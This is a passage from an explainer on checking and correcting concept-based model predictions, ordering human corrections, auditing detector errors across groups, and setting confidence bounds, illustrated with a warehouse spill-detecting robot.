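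In a counterpart to the deleted wash station, Skirzyński and colleagues imposed a plausible but wrong constraint that set the weight on knees to zero. Accuracy without corrections rose because the detector's readings of knees were useless. But the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to between 1 and 2, and with those corrections the unconstrained model was more accurate. An overseer who tests a deletion only on uncorrected readings could remove the concept that people are best placed to supply.

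Since checking takes time, it matters which readings people check first. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared orders of correction in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. On bird photographs, halving the number of misidentified birds took 43 corrections per photograph in random order, but only 12 when people started with the readings the detector was least certain about. On images of skin conditions, the best method was to start with the concepts whose correction was expected to change the prediction most, though its advantage over random order was smaller.

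For the warehouse robot, reports of spills away from the station are the best ones to check. In 1,000 situations there are 100 such reports, and 36 are real. If a supervisor checked them all correctly and the robot slowed for the real spills, the total cost would fall by 18, half of what perfect knowledge of every floor would save. These corrections would not change the tree's decisions, but they would change those of a rule based on the probability of a spill, since a confirmed spill raises that probability to 1.

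Small detector errors can also undermine a plan to have people handle only the difficult cases. In a second test by Skirzyński and colleagues, models checked completed Sudoku grids and referred the uncertain ones to a person. Each grid has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Blurring the images lowered each detector's accuracy by only a few percentage points, but the share of grids with at least one wrong reading rose from a quarter to more than half. The share of grids that a concept bottleneck model could decide alone with 99% accuracy fell from 80% to 59%.

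### The evidence an audit needs

An audit of the robot's behaviour, like the statistical corrections, needs a random sample of all situations, labelled by a method that does not share the detector's errors. Auditors who check only the places where the robot stopped can find needless stops but not spills that the detector missed.

Comparing a detector's errors across groups and settings requires enough labels in each one. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) audits a model that detects depression from health records, using 872 patients with trusted labels and 28,766 without. The audit focuses on the shares of ill and healthy patients that the model flags in each group. About 27% of the patients were not White, so if the labelled sample had the same mix, it contained only about 235 non-White patients, and fewer with depression.

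Fiedler recommends that reports on language-model judges state the sensitivity, specificity and J, each with a confidence interval, and whether the compared models share error rates. If J is low or differs between models, the evaluators should weaken their claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. Likewise, a warehouse report on two sites should give each site's specificity next to its spill rate.

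The final margin of error has to include the uncertainty from the labelled sample, which can be large even when the result looks perfect. Suppose an inspector checks 100 random situations, finds 20 spills, and sees that the robot slowed for all of them. At 95% confidence, the company can claim only that the robot slows for at least 86% of spills in the conditions the inspector sampled. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 spills without a miss, or roughly 1,500 random inspections.
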